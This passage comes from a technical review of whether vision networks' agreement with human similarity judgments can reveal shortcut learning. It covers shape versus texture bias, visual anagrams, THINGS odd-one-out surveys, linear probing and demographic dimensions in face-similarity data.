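| ResNet-50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

The lines alone caused about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss and two thirds of the modern one's. The team point out that the lines also slightly interrupt the object's outlines, so some of this loss still comes from damage to shape. They didn't run this control with the 6-by-6 grid used for the main result, but the lines must account for part of that result too.

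This makes the improvement from 28 to 62 percent harder to interpret. The modern recipe includes blanking out rectangles and pasting rectangles from one picture into another, so the network was trained on pictures with artificial edges. The team acknowledge that this training resembles their tests. However, it can't fully explain the improvement, because the lines alone hurt both ResNets about equally.

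Jiang and colleagues tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of handcrafted features and compute J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − J(damaged) / J(original)

The SDI is 0 if the classes remain as separable as before and rises as they become harder to separate. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy on texture-damaged pictures than on shape-damaged ones, the opposite of the Berlin result.

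The index may not explain the reversed result, because Jiang and colleagues also used different methods to damage the pictures. They replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which destroys more of the outlines, and bent the pictures instead of cutting them up. In a pilot test with one fixed setting for each method, before any matching on the index, four of the five networks did worse with blur than with bending. ResNet-50 kept 64 percent of its accuracy with blur and 72 percent with bending. The index also depends on the chosen handcrafted features, and networks may use others.

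So it is still unclear whether convolutional networks depend more on shape or on texture. The Berlin study gives stronger evidence that networks differ from people, because both saw the same damaged pictures. Unequal damage can't explain why people did better than the networks on both kinds of picture.

### Medical and aerial images

The Berlin team also trained ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. To compare collections with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and performance on the undamaged images as 1:

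relative accuracy = (A(damaged) − A(chance)) / (A(original) − A(chance))

The medical networks relied most on colour. They lost considerable accuracy on most of the datasets when the images were converted to greyscale, except on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The aerial networks relied on texture and also lost accuracy without colour. Pretraining on ImageNet made the aerial networks less sensitive to texture and colour, in some cases by as much as 20 percent.

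No people classified these images, so the results can't show whether the networks differ from a pathologist or a map-maker. They also don't show whether the cues are legitimate. Colour in a picture of blood cells may reflect the type of cell or how a laboratory stained the slide. Farmland and housing estates often form repeated patterns in aerial images, so texture may be a legitimate cue there, but a rule that treated reliance on texture as a shortcut would have flagged the networks for all five aerial collections.

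### Same pieces, different animal

In a visual anagram, sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Doshi and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture that fits a caption.

At each step, the program estimates which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then rearranges the pieces and makes a second estimate for an elephant. It moves the second estimate back into the original arrangement and combines the two. The pieces of the finished picture look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background, so their surface appearance provides few cues to which animal is shown.

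The test uses nine animals and 72 pairs of pictures. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. If x and x′ are the two pictures in a pair and y and y′ their labels, the Configural Shape Score over N pairs is

CSS = (1/N) Σ [f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′]

where f(x) is the network's answer and the bracket counts as 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Independent guesses would score 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. A network that only took stock of the pieces and ignored their arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score zero.

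Two networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy can score very differently on the anagrams. A ViT-B/16 vision transformer trained on labelled pictures classified 76.4 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly and got 24 percent of the anagram pairs right (17 pairs). SigLIP, a network of the same design that learned to match pictures with captions, classified 75.0 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly and got 78 percent of the anagram pairs right (56 pairs).

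Of the 86 networks, caption-trained transformers and DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels, scored best and came close to the human participants' score. The human test was small and used icons, like the experiment that the Berlin team criticised, but icons matter less here because there is no competing texture answer that they could steer people away from.

A network might conceivably score well on the anagrams using only the joins between pieces. If so, BagNets should do well, because they process only small patches of an image. The version with 33-pixel patches scored only 5.5 percent on anagrams, though it classified 61 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. The test was also small, with only 72 pairs, but the networks ranked almost identically on a later set of 1,440 pairs, with a correlation of 0.99.

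Network design also affects the score. The supervised ViT-B/16 that scored 24 percent encodes the absolute position of each image patch. Versions that encode the patches' relative positions scored between 39 and 53 percent. In a middle layer of DINOv2, letting each patch exchange information only with its immediate neighbours sharply lowered the score, while blocking exchange with those neighbours made little difference. According to *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), high-scoring networks keep precise position information into their deeper layers while combining evidence from distant parts of the picture.

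### Why stylized training doesn't help

Stylized training, adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units each raised shape bias in the networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, with little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. This happened even though Doshi and colleagues used a stricter version of shape bias. If S is the number of shape answers, T the number of texture answers and N the number of images, their version is

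√(S / (S + T)) × √(S / N)

The second factor lowers the score of a network that recognises few shapes.

Stylized training teaches a network not to classify images by texture. This is enough to change its answer on a cue-conflict image from "elephant" to "cat". It doesn't help with an anagram, because both pictures have the same texture and the network still has to use the arrangement of the pieces. Stylized training doesn't require that skill, since a cat repainted in the style of a watercolour still has ears and paws, and a network can learn to detect those one at a time. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced a stylized ResNet-50, they often found small fragments, not the whole object.

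Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) provide an independent check in *Semantic Apertures*. They reduced 600 photographs to black cut-outs on grey, keeping the outlines and some internal edges.

| Network | Photographs | Black cut-outs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 91.0% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-50, stylized training | 76.0% | 21.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 81.3% | 12.4% |
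| SigLIP2 | 91.0% | 65.1% |

The stylized network did worse than the ordinary one, even after accounting for its lower accuracy on photographs. It kept 28 percent of its original accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 35 percent. This fits the anagram results, but the comparison includes only three ResNets, one for each kind of training, so it is not a controlled test of the training methods.

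### Arrangement and backgrounds

In a separate test, similar to the cow on grass example, Doshi and colleagues measured whether networks classify pictures by the object or its background. Networks with high Configural Shape Scores tended to rely more on the object, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The Configural Shape Score also correlated better with resistance to image noise (0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias).

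Shape bias and the Configural Shape Score correlate at 0.64. Combining this figure with each measure's correlation with reliance on the object shows that, among networks with the same Configural Shape Score, shape bias correlates with reliance on the object at about −0.33. In these networks, a higher shape bias goes with slightly more reliance on the background, so shape bias appears to be informative about backgrounds only because it overlaps with the Configural Shape Score.

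Something other than better use of shape may protect networks from being misled by backgrounds, since the high scorers also tend to have larger and more varied training sets. Many of the 86 networks are closely related, so they aren't 86 independent observations. The anagrams also have plain backgrounds, so a network could recognise every anagram and still identify cows by grass.

### Which pictures a network treats as similar

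Doshi and colleagues also compared similarities inside the networks, using 60 pairs of pictures of each of three kinds: different animals made from the same pieces, different animals made from different pieces, and the same animal made from different pieces.

In a ResNet-50, which had a Configural Shape Score of 17 percent, pictures made from the same pieces were the most similar at every layer. A picture of a wolf was therefore more similar to an elephant made from the same pieces than to another wolf. EVA-CLIP, a large caption-trained transformer that scored 78 percent, showed the same pattern in its early layers. Just past the middle layers, the animal shown began to affect similarity, and in the final layers sharing pieces made almost no difference.

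Across all the networks, the animal's influence on similarity in the last layer had a correlation of 0.80 with the Configural Shape Score, and the pieces' influence had a correlation of −0.70. The relationship also held within DINOv2, which wasn't trained to classify pictures. This is good evidence that similarity structure can reveal which cue a network uses, at least when the pictures separate the cues as cleanly as anagrams do. However, the researchers already knew which cues to separate, and they defined the desired grouping by the animal's name rather than by asking people to judge similarity.

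### Preferring, needing and being able

People can use the overall layout of an image but seldom need it, because an ordinary photograph of a cat, for example, contains plenty of other evidence. They kept 97 percent of their accuracy when the Berlin team shuffled nine large pieces of a photograph, but they are also good at anagrams, which are impossible without using layout.

For a standard ResNet-50, the same experiments give a different picture.

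| What the test measures | Test | Standard ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Cue-conflict images | Texture in 78% of shape-or-texture answers | Shape in 96% |
| Need | Shuffling nine pieces | Loses 17% of its accuracy | Lose 3% |
| Ability | Anagrams | Both animals right in 17% of pairs | Above the best networks |

Shuffling reduced the network's accuracy more than people's, even though the network is much worse at using the layout. Retained accuracy therefore doesn't measure skill. A viewer may lose little because it has many other cues to fall back on, or because it never used the damaged cue. For a similar reason, Kihara and colleagues treat cue-conflict images and shuffled pictures as complementary tests, and they used both on their edge-trained network.

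The distinction also removes some of the disagreement about texture bias. The Berlin team say that convolutional networks depend on local shape, while Doshi and colleagues say that most vision models depend on local texture. Doshi and colleagues count everything inside an anagram piece as local, but each piece is a quarter of the picture's width, large enough to hold an ear or an eye. The Berlin team used pieces a sixth of the width, which cut such parts up. A network that recognised animals by medium-sized fragments would do badly on both tests, and the Berlin team would say it relied on shape while Doshi and colleagues would say it relied on texture.

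Calling those fragments a shortcut would need further evidence, because an ear is as much a part of a cat as its fur is. There is more reason to suspect a shortcut in the supervised ViT-B/16, which reached 76 percent on ImageNet with little ability to use overall layout and so must have relied on something else. The anagrams can't show whether it relied on ears and fur or on backgrounds.

Shuffling the pieces of an image would not reveal a background shortcut. A network that identified cows by grass would keep most of its accuracy, because the grass would still be there after the pieces had moved. It could easily beat the standard ResNet-50's 28 percent and look more human while still relying on the background. CLIP's close match with people across the four kinds of damage is therefore weak evidence that it ignores backgrounds.

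A network may also hold information that its answers don't use. Vadaei and colleagues made pictures that look like an object's shape wiped into a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through the gap. DINOv2 identified the object in 6 percent of them, while a new classifier trained on DINOv2's internal activity identified it in 36 percent. However, the new classifier had only 100 classes to choose from, compared with 1,000 for the original, and it may have used information other than shape. A comparison based on internal activity could find information about the object that the network's answers don't show.

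Vadaei and colleagues also gave 498 of these pictures to people and to two current vision-language models, with ten possible answers for each. People identified 70 percent of the objects, GPT-6 Luna 52 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79 percent. Gemini differs from people because it is better at finding the hidden shape.

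## Surveys of pretrained models against human similarity judgments

Surveys of pretrained models measure how well dozens of networks agree with existing human similarity judgments of ordinary photographs. Unlike tests of shape, texture and layout, they don't require researchers to choose a cue first. If divergence from people is a good general warning of shortcuts, these surveys should provide evidence of that.

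Most surveys use the THINGS judgments, which are 4.70 million odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects, reported in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. According to *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, the participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The objects include animals and tools, but also "baby", "boy" and "grass".

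The 4.7 million judgments cover the objects sparsely. The 1,854 objects form about 1.7 million pairs, so any given pair came up only about eight times, usually with an unrelated third object. If a cow and a camel appear with a spoon, for example, almost anyone would group the two animals. Ten hoofed animals form only 120 of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million random choices would probably include none of those 120. Participants also saw only one photograph of each object, so the judgments can't separate an object from its background.

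### What raises agreement

Muttenthaler and colleagues used the first 1.46 million choices to survey networks trained on labelled, unlabelled or captioned pictures. A network's odd-one-out accuracy was almost unrelated to both its ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.099) and its number of parameters.

The training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, mattered much more than the network's design. Agreement with people varied substantially among ResNet-50s trained with different objectives, but hardly changed among different designs trained with the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied a lot. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned both to match two versions of one picture and to tell different pictures apart agreed with people better than those that only learned to match, which ranked higher on ImageNet.

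Training data also mattered. The best models were trained on captioned pictures or on JFT-3B, a huge private collection of labelled photographs. After the team adjusted each network's activations to fit human choices, these models reached 60 to 61.5 percent on objects held out of the fitting, against a ceiling of about 67 percent. The caption-trained models scored about the same whether they were trained on 400 million images or 6.6 billion, so more data alone probably won't close the gap. The team found the same overall pattern in two smaller studies, in which 20 people each arranged 118 or 144 pictures on a screen by similarity.

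ImageNet accuracy did predict success well on odd-one-out tasks where a fixed scheme of categories, rather than people's choices, determined the correct answer. People's choices must therefore reflect more than the categories that classifiers learn.

These results complicate the use of similarity scores to detect shortcuts. Two ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs were exposed to the same spurious cues, but their scores could differ considerably because of their training objectives. The survey didn't test whether they had learned different shortcuts. If they hadn't, a fixed cut-off could flag one of them only because of its objective.

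Breaking the score down helps a little. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted triplets by the property that linked the two most similar objects. Most networks did well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. Networks trained on ImageNet also made many mistakes on triplets on which people should agree almost unanimously, while the caption-trained models and the JFT model made almost none. An error on such a triplet is a better reason for suspicion than a low average, because human disagreement can't explain the error.

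### Later surveys

The finding about size does not hold in every study. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared 86 models with people learning a hidden rule. In one task, 91 people learned which of two cartoon dinosaurs would want each pictured object. In another, 82 people learned which of two pictures would earn them more points. The rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. For each network, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to the same feedback a person had received and used it to predict that person's next choice.

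Larger networks predicted people's choices better (ρ = 0.48), as did networks trained on more images (ρ = 0.52). These correlations are weaker evidence about size than Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparisons within families of models, because they pool networks that differ in many ways and the largest networks often have the largest training sets. Demircan and colleagues' results support the earlier finding about training objectives. Among networks of the same size trained on the same picture collection, those trained to match pictures with captions did better than those trained on the pictures alone, though the captions may have helped by supplying extra information.

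*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort pictures into very broad classes matched the THINGS judgments better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including many trained on far more data. This makes sense if most triplets depend on broad differences, such as animal versus tool. It also suggests that a network can score very well without having learned to distinguish a cow from a camel, which is the kind of task where a background shortcut would cause errors.

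Researchers have also given the odd-one-out task to language models, which can answer from the names of the objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Du and colleagues fitted 66 dimensions to choices by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts pictures. The dimensions from both models aligned strongly with those from people.

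ChatGPT-3.5 could match human similarity judgments well without any photographs as input, so information about what the objects are is enough for a good match. A vision model that used the wrong evidence, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it, could therefore still have a human-like similarity structure if its last layer mainly encoded the animal it had recognised.

However, newer multimodal models don't always match people well. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text or pictures into lists of numbers for comparison. Text-only models agreed with human comparisons 57 to 69 percent of the time, and multimodal ones only 52 to 57 percent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 15 vision encoders and 30 larger models on two principles of perceptual grouping, including the tendency to see a broken outline as a complete figure. It found differences from people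 that did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Neither study examined whether the models that differed from people were using shortcuts.

The level of detail in the judgments also matters. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) measured how well people could predict where a model's internal features would respond in a new picture. Agreement with people on fine visual similarity was high for every model and didn't predict how well people did, while agreement on broad, semantic similarity was a better predictor. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 (p = 0.036) between THINGS agreement and one measure of interpretability, but that p-value implies a sample of only about six models. Interpretable features would help an engineer look for a shortcut, but a model with such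 features may still have one.

### The network as a participant

An odd-one-out score doesn't show what a network and people disagree about. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) identified these disagreements by treating VGG-16 as a participant in the experiment.

They gave the network 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 of each object, and recorded its activity in the last layer before the class labels. They then calculated its odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets, much as described earlier but with the dot product instead of the cosine. The dot product multiplies two photographs' activations unit by unit and adds up the products. For the human data, they used the existing 4.7 million choices.

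Next, they fitted a table of numbers to each set of choices, with a row for each item and a column for each dimension. The dot product of two rows had to predict how likely the two items were to stay together. The fitting method pushed most entries to zero, so each item had only a few properties. It also ruled out negative entries, so one dimension couldn't cancel another and items could be similar only because of something they shared. The team started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that applied to hardly any items. This left 70 for the network and 68 for people.

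Two raters then looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension and classed the dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They didn't know which dimensions came from people. They agreed about 82 percent of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Twelve other people wrote labels for the network's dimensions.

People's dimensions were mostly semantic, such as whether something is food. The network also had semantic dimensions, but more of its dimensions were visual, such as "round" or "green", or a mix of the two. The same was true of four other networks, although the difference was smaller for CLIP. To check the raters' labels, the team predicted each dimension from a numerical representation of the objects' names. The predictions were better for the dimensions the raters had called semantic, so the pattern did not come only from the raters' judgment.

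### Finding a suspect cue

Ordinary representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a correlation of 0.55 between VGG-16's representations and people's. Because that number is compatible with almost any explanation, Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension with the most similar network dimension and looked for pictures that scored high on one but low on the other.

The most interesting case is the matched animal dimensions, where some animals scored high for people but very low for the network, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high for the network. Photographs of animals often include cages, so the network may have learned to associate wire mesh with animals, much as another network might associate grass with cows. Mahner and colleagues don't claim this. But the comparison leads to this specific suspicion without anyone having to think of cages beforehand, and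 an engineer could test it with photographs of empty cages.

To find out what drove each dimension, the researchers used linear regression to predict dimension scores from the network's activity, which let them score new or altered pictures. When they turned a white toilet black, made some bottles more curved and changed the background behind a manhole, the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as their labels suggested. Heat maps of important image regions, and artificial pictures generated to score highly on a dimension, also seemed to confirm the labels. Only the direct comparison with people revealed that the animal dimension included cages.

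To see which dimensions mattered for the choices, the team deleted them one at a time and recalculated the probabilities. Suppose a network has one dimension for animals and one for grass, and three photographs have these scores:

| Photograph | Animal | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 2 |
| Camel on sand | 1 | 0 |
| Tractor on grass | 0 | 2 |

The dot product is 4 for the cow and the tractor, 1 for the cow and the camel, and 0 for the camel and the tractor. By the formula for odd-one-out choices given earlier, the camel is the odd one out with probability 0.94. The grass dimension decides this choice, since removing it lowers the probability to 0.21 and makes the tractor the most likely odd one out. Removing the animal dimension instead raises the probability slightly, to 0.96.

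Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions behind people's and a network's odd-one-out choices across 10 million triplets. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for the network's. In a sizable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice but relied on quite different dimensions. Odd-one-out accuracy counts these triplets as agreement, so it would miss any shortcut among them.

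### Why a visual dimension is not yet a shortcut

The network's visual dimensions are not necessarily shortcuts. Redness is good evidence that something is a strawberry, and roundness that something is a ball. A visual dimension is suspicious only if the network uses it in place of something else, as it might use mesh in place of an animal.

Semantic dimensions can be spurious cues too. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions underlying human similarity judgments of objects, including "outdoors", "white" and "feminine (stereotypical)". If a classifier labelled animals as cows because they were outdoors, comparing its dimensions with people's would not reveal the problem, because people also use that property to judge similarity.

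Mahner and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep backgrounds from influencing people's similarity judgments. For 300 triplets, they told one group of participants to concentrate on the object and another to concentrate on the whole image, with 622 people in the final analysis. Answers agreed about as well between the two groups as within the object group. Either people largely ignored the backgrounds in both groups or the instruction didn't change how much they used them.

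A more basic limitation is that Mahner and colleagues' dimensions describe odd-one-out choices calculated from the network's activity. VGG-16 is built to label pictures, and the part of the network that produces the labels may give a dimension much more or less weight than it has in those choices. When the team altered pictures, they tracked the dimension scores but not the labels. To establish a shortcut, they would need to remove the cage from a picture and check whether the network still labels the animal correctly.

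Comparing models with one another doesn't settle whether they rely on shortcuts either. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) fits 50 dimensions to each of 162 vision models and scores each dimension by how universal it is across models. A shortcut could also score as universal, because many models could learn the same background cue if, for example, most photographs of cows show grass.

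### Can the best-fitting model be the wrong one?

Researchers surveying pretrained models often adjust each model's activations before comparing the model with people. In linear probing, they learn a matrix of weights from human choices and multiply the activations by it. The matrix can strengthen some features, weaken others and mix them together.

Psychology offers a good reason to allow this. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can predict human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. The earlier system with 99 background units and one animal unit would also pass a probing test, since it looked wrong only because the background took up so much of its activity.

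However, probing would also make a network that classified by background appear free of that shortcut, as long as its activity contained information about the animal. On the 40 photographs of cows and camels, a model in which the background accounted for 80 percent of the squared distance between images scored 0.22 against human similarity judgments. Probing could raise that score to 1.00 by setting the background's weight to zero, but the model would still classify cows on sand as camels.

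Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how much probing changes the scores of 20 models. These are some of their results, as the percentage of human choices each model predicted correctly:

| Model | No fitting | One weight per unit | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| VGG-19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
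| ResNet-50 | 45.7 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2 | 41.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the 20 models shrank from 16.8 points without fitting to 8.9 points with a fitted full matrix. DINOv2 gained the most of the six models shown.

DINOv2's unfitted score was lower than ResNet-50's, yet the DINOv2 family did much better than a ResNet-50 on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams, and networks that did well on those tended to rely more on the object than on its background. A cut-off between 41.3 and 45.7 percent would flag DINOv2 and pass ResNet-50, which is probably the wrong way round for detecting reliance on backgrounds.

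Avitan and Golan then tested whether the model that best predicts a set of choices is the one that produced them. They first fitted each of the 20 models to the human judgments and adjusted its randomness to match how much people disagree. They used one of these fitted models to generate artificial choices, as if it were the human population. They then fitted all 20 original models, including the one behind the artificial choices, to those choices. The test succeeded if the true model made the best predictions on new images.

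They ran 600 such simulations for each size of dataset. Guessing would have identified the true model 5 percent of the time. They identified it less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training choices, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is more typical of a real experiment. Even with 4.2 million, they identified it less than 80 percent of the time.

CLIP ResNet-50 was often wrongly identified as the source of choices that another model had generated. Its similarity structure was already close to people's, so fitting hardly changed it. Models that fitting changed a lot were more likely to be misidentified when they had generated the choices. Fitting pulls every model towards the human similarity structure, which removes much of what distinguished them. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help.

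Adding ten more models lowered the success rate to about 70 percent, and the best-fitting model had the right general type of training objective only 73.7 percent of the time. This is relevant to the finding that caption-trained models agree best with people, since Muttenthaler and colleagues saw that advantage clearly only after fitting. Their finding that the objective matters for ResNet-50s doesn't depend on probing.

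Avitan and Golan found that the more freely they let the models adjust, the better the models predicted choices, but the harder it became to tell which model had produced those choices. They recommend testing on images chosen to make the models disagree, like the controversial faces described earlier, and restricting how far the weights can change.

Real comparisons are harder than these simulations because the human visual system is never among the candidate models. The 20 models also differed widely in design and training. Two copies of one network, one with a background shortcut and one without, would be much more alike, and probably even harder to tell apart by probing.

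### Agreement and robustness

If agreement with people means that a model uses reliable cues, models that agree more should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this on 144 models in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. They took each model's scores on 105 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour. The library also includes engineering tests, such as accuracy on blurred pictures. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a program that searches for tiny changes to a picture that make a network mislabel it.

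The table shows what share of the variation in robustness each average score explained, for attacks that could change a pixel's brightness by up to a quarter of a step, half a step or one full step on a 255-step scale.

| Average score | Quarter step | Half step | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Match with human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering tests | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

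The best figure for human behaviour, 5.7 percent, corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.24, and the relationship disappeared under stronger attacks. The engineering tests, which don't involve people, were better predictors of robustness to the two weaker attacks. These results are only indirect evidence about similarity judgments, because just one of the roughly 40 behavioural benchmarks uses the THINGS choices, and many of the others measure whether networks and people make the same mistakes when naming objects.

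Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Against the strongest attack, robust models tended to process texture more like the visual cortex does and to give more shape answers on cue-conflict images. Hoak and colleagues conclude that making models more human-like in these ways could make them more secure. But 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance alone.

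Adversarial training may be a simpler explanation for the link with shape bias. Some of the 144 models had undergone this training, which directly teaches a network to resist adversarial attacks and also raises its shape bias. A few such models could produce the correlation even if using shape did not improve robustness.

Other studies also give mixed results. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports that models whose activity better matches human brain scans tend to generalise better. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reviews some studies in which larger models coped better with unfamiliar kinds of picture, but their pattern of right and wrong answers across images still matched people's poorly.

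None of these studies isolates a spurious cue. Changing each pixel by one brightness step leaves the grass under a cow looking the same, so a network that relied on the grass to recognize cows could still pass the test. The closest evidence so far comes from Ding and colleagues, who predicted which language models would fail on HANS, but they compared the models with another network, not with people.

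The missing study would take fairly little work. Researchers could take the models from an existing survey, measure how much their accuracy drops when objects' backgrounds are swapped, and correlate that drop with the models' agreement with human judgments on THINGS. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant with Avitan and Golan's 20 models, but only about 0.16 with 144 models.

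## Faces: when human similarity itself follows demographic lines

The wire mesh in VGG-16's animal dimension looked suspicious because a cage isn't part of what people mean by an animal. Shortcuts are harder to detect with faces, because people use sex, age and ethnicity to judge which faces look alike. A program that screens job applicants by video shouldn't classify them by these traits, but one that did might agree very well with human similarity judgments.

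### 638,180 choices among faces

In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected odd-one-out judgments of faces, much as the THINGS researchers did for objects. They chose 4,921 portraits of adults facing roughly forwards from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 Flickr portraits. To get a varied set, they sorted the portraits into 56 groups by apparent ethnicity, age and gender, then sampled from every group. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,645 annotators made 638,180 usable choices, one per triplet, covering about 0.003 percent of the possible triplets.

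Participants were asked to pick the person who looked least like the other two and to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background. The team recorded who made each choice and their self-reported age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity.

They then trained a small ResNet to predict the choices. For each face i, the network produces a list of numbers, where wᵢₖ is the face's score on dimension k. Each annotator a also has a mask, a list of weights mₐₖ between 0 and 1. The similarity of faces i and j for that annotator is

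Sₐ(i,j) = Σₖ mₐₖ² wᵢₖ wⱼₖ

and these similarities go into the odd-one-out formula given earlier. Someone who pays no attention to the length of a face, for example, should end up with a weight near 0 on that dimension. The network and the masks learn together from the choices. Andrews and colleagues also trained a version without masks, which treats all annotators alike. It had 128 dimensions available but used only 22, and eight of those were near-duplicates of another, with correlations above 0.9.

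### Which networks agree with people

To find the noise ceiling, the team showed 1,000 new triplets to 22 to 25 people each. On average, 65.5 percent of people chose the most popular answer, so a model that predicts the same answer for everyone can't do better than that. A second test used 56 new faces in all 27,720 possible triplets. These are some of the results, as the percentage of human choices that each network predicted:

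| Network | Original faces | New faces |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the judgments, with masks | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| Trained on the judgments, without masks | 62.0 | 57.5 |
| FairFace (age, gender and ethnicity) | 55.9 | 51.9 |
| CelebA (40 attributes, such as "pale skin") | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| FairFace, predicted categories only | 51.7 | 47.7 |
| ArcFace (identity) | 51.6 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 46.6 | 41.7 |

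The network with masks beat the ceiling because it can predict different answers for different people.

Among the networks that weren't trained on the human judgments, FairFace matched them best, although it learns to predict only age, gender and ethnicity. It did better than ArcFace, which learns to recognise individuals and so has to tell apart two young men of the same ethnicity. The row for predicted categories uses only FairFace's final predictions, so two faces with the same predicted age group, gender and ethnicity are treated as identical. Even this crude description matched the human judgments about as well as ArcFace did.

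A cut-off at 54 percent on the original faces would therefore flag ArcFace and pass FairFace. FairFace isn't using a shortcut, since it is supposed to predict demographic categories. But if a company built a hiring program on it, those categories would be the easiest cues for the program to use, and the company would get no warning from the high similarity score.

The choice of faces probably helped FairFace. Andrews and colleagues used its ethnicity estimates to form the 56 groups and sampled from every group, which made demographic differences between the faces unusually common. If the groups had been the same size, only about one random triplet in 3,000 would have come from a single group, where people would have to judge similarity by something other than these differences.

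### Demographic dimensions without demographic labels

The more direct evidence comes from the 22 dimensions. For each one, the team arranged faces in a grid from the highest scores on the left to the lowest on the right. They asked annotators to describe what changed across the grid and sorted the descriptions into topics such as "gender expression", "ancestry" and "face shape". They also checked which labels the CelebA and FairFace networks gave to the highest-scoring faces.

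Individual dimensions were interpreted as male, female, black, white, East Asian, South Asian, elderly and young. Others corresponded to wide faces, long faces, baldness and facial hair. The annotators were never asked to assign anyone to a category, and the network was trained without such labels. It learned the categories because the annotators had relied on them, or on features that go with them, when making their choices.

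The dimensions are graded. The Chicago Face Database includes ratings of how typical each face is of its gender or race, and faces rated more typical tended to score higher on the matching dimension. The dimensions also predicted demographic labels in six collections, including that one, about as well as networks trained on such labels. Andrews and colleagues don't condone using the dimensions to classify people by race or gender, because nobody can tell a person's racial or gender identity from a photograph.

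A demographic proxy can therefore look like normal human perception, so a comparison with human judgments can miss it. Comparing individual dimensions, which exposed the cages in VGG-16, wouldn't help much either, because a network's "male" dimension would have an obvious human counterpart.

The comparison can even flag a working network and pass a faulty one. Suppose developers want a program to detect smiles, and the women in their training photographs smile more often than the men. People then judge the similarity of four faces: a smiling woman, an unsmiling woman, a smiling man and an unsmiling man. If they follow the instruction to ignore expression, they will probably group the faces by sex. A network that detects smiles correctly then has a correlation of −0.5 with the human judgments, by the same arithmetic as for the cows and camels, while a network that uses sex as a proxy for smiling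 has a correlation of 1.

Real annotators would produce a slightly less clean reversal, because they didn't fully follow the instruction. Two of the 22 dimensions corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions.

### Measuring imbalance without labels

The same dimensions can help find the conditions that lead to a demographic shortcut. If most of the people labelled "hired" in a training set are men, a network can learn to use sex to predict that label. Checking for this imbalance normally requires demographic labels, which many datasets lack and which data-protection law may restrict.

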